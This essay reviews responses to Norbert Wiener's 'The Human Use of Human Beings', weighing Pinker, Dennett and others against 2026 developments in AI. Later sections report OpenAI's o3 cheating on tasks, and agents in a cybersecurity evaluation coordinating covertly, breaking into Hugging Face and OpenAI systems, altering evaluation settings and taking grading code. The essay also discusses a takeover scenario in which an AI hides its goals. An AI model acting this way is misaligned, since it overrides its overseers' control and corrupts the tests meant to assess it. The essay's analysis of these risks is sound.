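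In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener says that to be worth having, information must add something substantially new to what the community already knows. He thought schoolboys dislike Shakespeare because his work seems to them a mass of familiar quotations. He also complained of novels by young men who only want the prestige of being novelists, and of correct mathematical papers "without body or spirit". Kaiser sees the influence of the Victorian critic Matthew Arnold in these views, and that of the nineteenth-century creed of art for art's sake in Wiener's belief that true artists would pay for the chance to work. Kaiser therefore places many of the book's central arguments closer to the nineteenth century than to the twenty-first.

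Kaiser slightly overstates the gap between Wiener's and Shannon's ideas of information. A line of Shakespeare that everybody expects is highly probable, so it carries few bits on Shannon's measure too, and Wiener wrote that the more probable a message is, the less information it gives. He didn't need to learn this from Shannon. According to *Reintroducing Wiener*, he had already described information in terms of the probability of possible messages in a classified report of 1942. But Kaiser is right that Wiener used the word in two senses, because random letters carry many bits yet have no body or spirit.

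The confusion matters because Wiener drew political conclusions from it. He treated information as the negative of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, and argued that it tends to decrease and is not conserved as energy is. He reasoned that a good commodity has to keep its value when it changes hands, and its pieces have to add up, as kilowatt-hours do. Because information does neither, he thought it unsuited to being bought and sold. He also thought it useless to keep scientific knowledge secret, because "there is no Maginot Line of the brain".

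None of this follows from the physics. A file in a safe does not lose its bits because the universe is becoming more disordered, and whether a secret leaks depends on people. Wiener's practical arguments are much better. He thought the only real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and Hiroshima had revealed that. Secrecy also hurts the side that practises it. During the war, three military projects needed to solve the same kind of integral equation. Wiener had helped to find the solution, but secrecy kept the projects from sharing it. He estimated the delay at six months to a year or more.

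Wiener predicted that Americans would buy and sell information, but he thought its nature made it a bad thing to trade. Kaiser finds the evidence mixed. Digital piracy supports Wiener, since songs and films get around paywalls. But Google, Facebook and Amazon have made enormous profits by collecting information, which shows that he was wrong about trade. Most of what they collect is streams of clicks and "likes", which Kaiser considers closer to Shannon's meaningless bits. The clicks aren't quite meaningless, though, because companies want them for what they reveal about the person clicking.

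One of Wiener's reassurances has held up less well. He thought machines could dominate people only in a society so run down that "the statistical differences among individuals are nil", but Kaiser points out that today's companies make their money from those differences.

Kaiser ends by asking what deep learning might become if it were aimed at meaningful information, as Wiener understood it, instead of bits. Language models have since moved toward that goal using Shannon's methods. In 1948 Shannon generated imitation English by choosing each word according to how often it follows the one before, which produced fragments such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Developers now train language models to predict the next word or part of a word from everything before it, and they score the predictions with a measure derived from Shannon's. The models write essays and answer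 questions, so a training method that ignores meaning has produced machines that handle it well. Neither Wiener's view of information nor Kaiser's contrast between meaningful information and bits would lead one to expect this.

### Brooks: worse than Wiener feared

In *The Inhuman Mess Our Machines Have Gotten Us Into*, Brooks agrees with Lloyd that Wiener had the wrong tools. He describes Wiener as a giant of an earlier era who analysed the world in continuous quantities, like a physicist. Alan Turing and von Neumann instead founded computing on strings of discrete symbols, and their approach prevailed. Brooks calls Wiener's account of information "weak and unconvincing". Lloyd takes Wiener's failures as a reason to doubt predictions of disaster, but Brooks thinks Wiener's view of computing "protected him from realizing just how bad things might get".

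The first of the two developments he has in mind is insecure software. Von Neumann's design keeps a program's instructions and its data in the same memory. If a programmer reserves too little room for an input, a longer one can overwrite the instructions. An attacker can therefore craft an input that replaces them with his own. Brooks blames the rush to exploit ever faster chips, in which programmers abandoned the usual care of engineers. Electricity, banking, transport and voting now depend on such software.

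The second development is that programs keep records of what their users do. Early computer scientists thought of a program as something that takes an input, returns an answer and stops. A web browser can return the page and also record the request, compare it with earlier ones and send its maker a model of the user. Companies combine these records with people's purchases and movements, and users agree to this in contracts they do not understand. In some countries, governments do the same to suppress dissent.

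Wiener anticipated more of this than Brooks allows, since the *machine à gouverner* would have run on just such data. But Wiener did not foresee that people would help build it in exchange for services they like. Brooks makes a strong case that computers can do great harm without any purposes of their own, and he thinks the remedy has to begin with moral leadership. He was also less sure than Lloyd that the digital approach had been right. In a later talk, *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor*, he asked whether the Macy Conferences, the post-war meetings at which Wiener and others developed cybernetics, had been right after all.

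### Dyson: analog control returns

George Dyson answers yes to that question. In *The Third Law*, he argues that the digital revolution only postponed Wiener's problem. In 1949, Wiener began warning of machines beyond human control, just as the first stored-program computers appeared. These needed human programmers, so his warnings seemed misplaced. Dyson thinks analog computing, which works with continuous quantities such as voltages, is now returning on top of the digital machines.

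Dyson illustrates the difference with the task of finding the middle of a road. A digital method measures the width in units and divides by two, while an analog method stretches a string across the road and folds it in half. The behavior of an analog system such as a brain depends on how its parts are connected, and there is no program to read. Dyson thinks large networks of digital computers now behave in the same way. Drivers who use an online traffic map report their speed to it and choose their routes by it, so the map changes the traffic it measures without central control. This is feedback in exactly Wiener's sense, and it is the bottom-up kind that Lloyd thought Wiener could not imagine.

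Dyson's "third law" is that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently. He adds that people can still build a system they do not understand, so their ignorance will not protect them. He gives no proof, so the law is best taken as a conjecture.

Lloyd called the choice between analog and digital "a false dichotomy" in his 2019 talk, because quantum mechanics is both. This does little to rebut Dyson, who also says there is no precise line between the two and cares mainly about whether a programmer is in control. His point about control has held up well. Today's leading AI models run on digital chips, not on the brain-like hardware whose rise he described, but their abilities lie in billions of numerical weights that no programmer wrote. Wiener's continuous mathematics was a poor guide to how engineers would build computers, though it may be a better guide to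 how the resulting systems behave.

### Lloyd's forecasts in late 2026

Lloyd wrote in 2019 that computers were far from enabling a robot to tidy a room, and that robots "still can't tie their own shoes". On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a new vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) called it the company's most capable model of this type. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box, which is close to tying a shoe.

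The detailed results are uneven. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reported that success rose from 0 to 93 per cent at closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 per cent at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0 to 52 per cent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right order with 96 per cent success, though 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) noted that Google did not disclose the number of attempts. Lloyd was right that such work is hard, but seven years later "far short" is no longer a fair description.

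His claim about self-improvement has aged worse. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, interviewing employees and examining internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's work. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

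METR measured progress with an index of benchmark scores. Anthropic's models have improved on this index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment gives two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

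A doubled rate of progress is not a singularity. Chalmers's loop requires each gain to bring the next one sooner, and a single estimate of the speed-up cannot show whether that is happening. Still, the evidence at Anthropic now points toward a singularity, whereas Lloyd said that the evidence from machine learning pointed away from one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

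Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Wiener doubted that anyone could keep scientific know-how secret for long, but he also wrote that a secret's value depends on time, and that an order in battle may need to stay secret for only an hour or two.

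## Pinker and Dennett: the danger lies in what people do with machines

Steven Pinker and Daniel Dennett both start from Wiener's view that the danger comes from people, not the machine itself. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, uses this view to argue that the fear of AI is overblown. Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University who died in 2024, used it to call for strict laws.

### Pinker sets one half of Wiener against the other

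In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker credits Wiener with explaining purpose scientifically, as feedback towards a goal. Wiener extended this account to societies, whose laws, customs and media carry information about problems to people who can correct them. Pinker argues that if Wiener was right, ideas shape history as surely as physics shapes the solar system. By the same account, a society is healthy if information from its members changes how it is governed.

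Pinker admires this half of Wiener. He calls the other half "tech prophecy", meaning warnings that technology will bring catastrophe on a heedless society, and he includes the genie and the machine à gouverner in it. He thinks the two halves conflict, because a society with working feedback will notice when a technology harms people and will change the technology or the rules. In his view, anyone who predicts disaster must be overlooking those rules or thinking them too weak to matter, a mistake he calls technological determinism.

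The two halves conflict less than Pinker suggests. In 1950 Wiener protested against organisations without feedback, and he feared what powerful machines would do in a society run by such organisations. Pinker gives good reasons to think that a society with healthy feedback can control its technology, but he also needs to show that our society has such feedback and that it works fast enough. He himself notes that badly adjusted feedback can make a society lurch and oscillate.

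### Surveillance

Pinker's main evidence is about surveillance. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, told Pinker's class of graduate students not to work on speech recognition, because he could imagine no use for it except government spying. Pinker replies that almost all the variation in freedom of thought comes from norms and institutions rather than technology. He points out that inquisitors burned heretics when people wrote with quills, and that Britain jailed the philosopher Bertrand Russell for pacifism when the newest technology was the wireless. Yet in the twenty-first century, when people are far more connected, American comedians mock their president every night.

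The same pattern appears across countries. The most technologically advanced ones score highest on democracy and human rights, while many technologically backward states routinely jail or kill their critics. Pinker explains that dissidents must reach many people to have an effect, so the police can trace them through their contacts with or without computers. Democracies could have put a camera in every bar and bedroom long ago, but they lacked the will and the means to impose this on people used to speaking their minds.

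This is good evidence that technology alone doesn't make a country repressive. It is much weaker evidence that technology makes no difference to a government that already wants to repress people. Rich democracies differ from poor dictatorships in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of cameras. A better test would keep the regime the same and vary the technology.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues came close to doing this with facial recognition in China. They collected 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 signed by police and other security agencies. They then followed each prefecture from quarter to quarter, adjusting for its usual level of purchases and for national trends.

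When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. A booming or badly run prefecture might have more unrest and also buy more software, so the economists repeated the estimate using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. Agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Agencies that had bought more AI later hired fewer police and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

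Beraja and colleagues also tested whether the software reduced unrest. Restless places buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused unrest. The researchers instead looked at what happened when the weather favoured protest, and found that the same weather produced less unrest in prefectures whose security agencies had already accumulated more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect. Government spending on repression also funded innovation. Two years after a company won its first security contract in a restless prefecture, it was producing about 49 per cent more software, and such contracts tripled the chance that a company would begin to export.

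Pinker could accept most of this. China's institutions decided what the cameras were for, and Beraja and colleagues do not believe that AI is the main reason for China's stability. They also cite research showing that social media has helped protest movements, so technology does not always favor the state. But their results contradict his stronger claim that technology explains almost none of the variation, because the regime stayed the same while better technology gave it more control. Local police in China had been buying such technology for years when Pinker wrote that one can "imagine hypothetical combinations" of totalitarians and advanced technology, but that in the real world only norms and laws need watching.

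Pinker does not seem to have changed his mind. The News page of his website lists an article he wrote for *The Times* in December 2025, headlined "1984 revisited: George Orwell would be relieved at how we've done".

### Does the takeover scenario refute itself?

Pinker discusses two fears about AI itself: that it will want to rule us, and that it will harm us by carrying out an order too literally. He answers the first by arguing that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". People want to dominate their rivals because they are the product of natural selection, which is a competition. An engineer who builds an intelligent machine need not build in the same desires.

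Pinker adds that intelligence is a collection of separate skills rather than a single power that can solve every problem. Each skill needs knowledge, and a machine has to gain much of it by testing explanations against the world, which takes time no matter how fast its processors are. The machine would also depend on people for power and chips. Pinker says people can avoid the threat of a malevolent computer that nobody can switch off by not building one.

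Stuart Russell also separates goals from intelligence, as in his example of suicide chess, but his argument about the off-switch does not depend on the machine being ambitious. He replies to people who plan to rely on the off-switch that they could as easily promise to beat a chess computer by making the right moves. He also answers the point about separate skills, arguing that if "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions, then "smarter than gorillas" means nothing either, and gorillas have nothing to fear from us.

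The second fear is Wiener's monkey's paw. For example, someone tells an AI to maintain the water level behind a dam, and it floods a town. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to see what its orders meant. In his view, intelligence consists of weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker intends, so engineers could not build an intelligent machine and forget to include these abilities.

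In his list of objections, Russell attributes a version of this argument to Rodney Brooks, not to Pinker, but his reply fits both. He says that a machine may understand people's objections and have no reason to heed them. Pinker's argument works only if a machine that understands what we meant by an order will also want to carry it out that way, and he has already rejected that assumption by distinguishing being smart from wanting something.

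Pinker could answer that engineers will train machines to do what people mean, and to a large extent they have. Language models are now good at working out what a user intends, so they are not much like a literal-minded genie. But OpenAI's o3 told METR that users would not want it to cheat, and it had cheated anyway. I think Russell has the better argument. The danger doesn't depend on a stupid misunderstanding, so the scenario does not refute itself. How likely it is depends in large part on how well engineers test the machines.

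### Pinker in 2026

Pinker has become blunter about the people who disagree with him. In a statement reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called discussions of AI as an existential threat "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, real AI and the history of technology. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the threat seriously, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thinks such debates reward zingers over truth. But he repeated that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which a machine turns our bodies into paper clips.

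Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied by citing Pinker's record as a forecaster. In 2022 the two discussed why GPT-3 could not reliably work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to succeed and, by his account, Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 succeeded easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". Since then, an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Pinker's 2019 description of AI systems as idiot savants, which succeed only where no abstract reasoning is needed, is no longer true.

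Alexander also disputes that intelligence is just a collection of unrelated skills. Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and similar patterns appear across animal species. He sees the same in AI, where the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training. This weakens Pinker's argument, but not his point that knowledge is slow to acquire. A drug still has to be tried on patients, whereas mathematics needs no laboratory, so a machine can make progress on fluid equations as fast as its chips allow. Unfortunately, software is more like mathematics, because an AI that attacks computers finds out immediately whether an attempt has worked.

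*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026), a much longer answer from November, begins with the scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers think they have solved alignment, gives people cures and prosperity, and later kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because they are in its way. Pinker finds this absurd and points out that the scenario's authors had called 2027 the single most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. But his argument about elementary blunders does not apply to this AI, which understands what people want and hides that it wants something else.

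Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical verdict on the exchange, Robbins (2026) says that Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". Pinker is right that nobody can calculate them from past cases. But calling a scenario preposterous is also an estimate of its probability, and he has no better data.

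### Dennett: tools, not colleagues

Dennett read *The Human Use of Human Beings* as a boy and found few clear mistakes when he reread it more than sixty years later. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, a magazine version of his essay, Dennett (2019) credits Wiener with seeing that AI would change people as well as imitate them. People accept a small drawback in exchange for a new power and soon cannot manage without it. Dennett compares this to our primate ancestors, who ate so much fruit that they lost the ability to make vitamin C.

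Dennett considered Wiener's phrase "helpless by themselves" the key one. He took it to mean that the machines are not agents at all, because nobody can move them by giving them reasons, and he thought it important to keep them that way. He once asked his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. The basic difficulty he saw was that a promise is credible only if whoever makes it has something to lose. An AI with a backup copy loses little if someone dismantles it, and prison would be little punishment. Responsibility therefore has to stay with people, who can be punished.

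Dennett worried that people would forget the difference. Weizenbaum had been dismayed at how easily ELIZA, a very shallow program, persuaded people that they were having a heart-to-heart talk. Companies add human touches to their products to get the same effect, which Dennett called false advertising. He wanted the state to license the operators of AI systems, as it licenses pharmacists. To qualify, operators would take a kind of inverted Turing test, in which examiners judge whether they can spot the gaps in a system's understanding. Manufacturers would have to publish long lists of known weaknesses and would face heavy penalties for any they "overlooked".

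By 2023 chatbots could pass for people in much of ordinary online life. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), an article for *The Atlantic*, Dennett argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. He thought convincing fake people would let the most powerful companies and governments control what citizens attend to, and citizens would end up "acquiescing to our own subjugation". Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and saying he wanted to outlaw making them. Aether Mug's *What's the Deal With Counterfeit People?* quotes his wish that executives and their technicians should risk life in prison. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, found it notable that Dennett was so scathing about an AI community in which he had many admirers.

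This is the same danger as the machine à gouverner, and here counterfeit people could supply the public ignorance that Father Dubarle thought the machine needed. Dennett explained well how this might happen, but he did not measure how much counterfeit people had changed anyone's politics. He also called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", which is a strong claim given that nuclear weapons exist.

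### How much law?

Pinker closes with Wiener's line that the danger comes "from what man makes of it". Both this line and the phrase "helpless by themselves" come from Wiener's discussion of the governing machine. Pinker and Dennett draw very different policies from that discussion because they distrust different people.

Pinker distrusts prosecutors because, he argues, American law contains so many vague statutes that an ordinary citizen unknowingly commits "three felonies a day", and the government can imprison anyone it chooses. He also thinks that panics about technology push governments into useless surveillance, and he considers new laws against speculative dangers dangerous in themselves. Dennett distrusted companies and had little faith that their customers would resist them. He thought people felt an almost overpowering urge to treat a talking machine as a person, so a polite norm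 against being fooled would fail while companies profited from breaking it.

Dennett has the better argument here, because counterfeit people damage a society's ability to correct its mistakes, which Pinker relies on. That ability depends on people being able to report what is happening to them and be believed. Dennett pointed out that a reputation for credibility is much easier to destroy than to protect. If forged recordings and invented citizens become common enough, people can still report problems, but nobody can tell which reports to believe.

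Pinker's best example also depends on law. Deaths from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the early twentieth century. He explains that governments and engineers learned from accident statistics and introduced many regulations and design changes. Feedback worked well here, and a good part of the response was compulsory. Pinker doesn't reject all regulation of AI, either. Robbins reads both him and Alexander as accepting that AI is dangerous and needs regulation, but opposing a ban.

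### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2019 Pinker thought it was obvious that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab", and at the time he was right. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

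By OpenAI's account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, five of the agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, building on other agents' work. They changed the settings of the evaluation and retrieved private grading code. This was a move toward taking over the lab, though they did not take it over.

The agents' apparent motive partly supports Pinker. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers. It reported none of the lust for power that Pinker thinks people wrongly project onto machines. But Russell and Wiener feared machines that pursue a goal narrowly, and hundreds of agents breaking into another company's systems to learn about their own scores closely matches that fear.

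The incident counts more heavily against Pinker's trust in testing. He could not believe that engineers would hand control to an AI "without testing how it works". But OpenAI was testing these agents when the break-in happened, and the harm arose from the test itself. Testing an agent's hacking skills is safe only if the test environment is secure enough to contain an agent with those skills.

It also undermines Dennett's use of Wiener. Philosophers can still argue about whether these agents were moved by reasons in Dennett's sense, but they were not helpless by themselves. Dennett had said only that machines did not "yet" have goals or strategies of their own. He wanted the law to keep it that way, but companies set out to build agents. His licensing scheme is hard to apply to 1,200 agents that coordinate among themselves, because it assumes a trained operator who watches a tool and answers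 for its errors. This is much less of a problem for his demand that the makers should pay.

### Did the norms work?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI*. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked the US government, in the 28 July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

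In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing AI, and warned that AI might be able to take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. Franzen (2026) reported all this in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but was still not worried about extinction. He was more worried that people would use AI to oppress other people, as Wiener had been about machines in 1950.

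Amodei became more specific in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Pinker can fairly claim some of this as support. Employees spoke up, a company's head asked for rules that would bind his own company, and a state went to court. Technological determinists who expect everyone to drift into disaster without noticing have to explain why so many people saw the danger and acted. But most of these people wanted something that did not yet exist. The letter and Amodei's proposals are requests to governments, and people who thought existing norms were enough would have had no reason to make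 them.

Regulation also met organised resistance. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the view that AI is best left unregulated, and that this view had gained ground in the White House. He acknowledged that well-funded groups were also campaigning on the other side. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks's suspicion has some basis, since a large company can often afford compliance better than a small one. The feedback had reached the government but had not yet produced a rule.

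The lawsuit came four months after the break-in, which is quick for a court case but very slow compared with the speed of the agents. The safety culture Pinker admires took most of a century to develop. Engineers learned from repeated accidents, and could improve their designs after each one because most people survived it. A compulsory wait between models would at least give people more time to understand each one before the next arrives.
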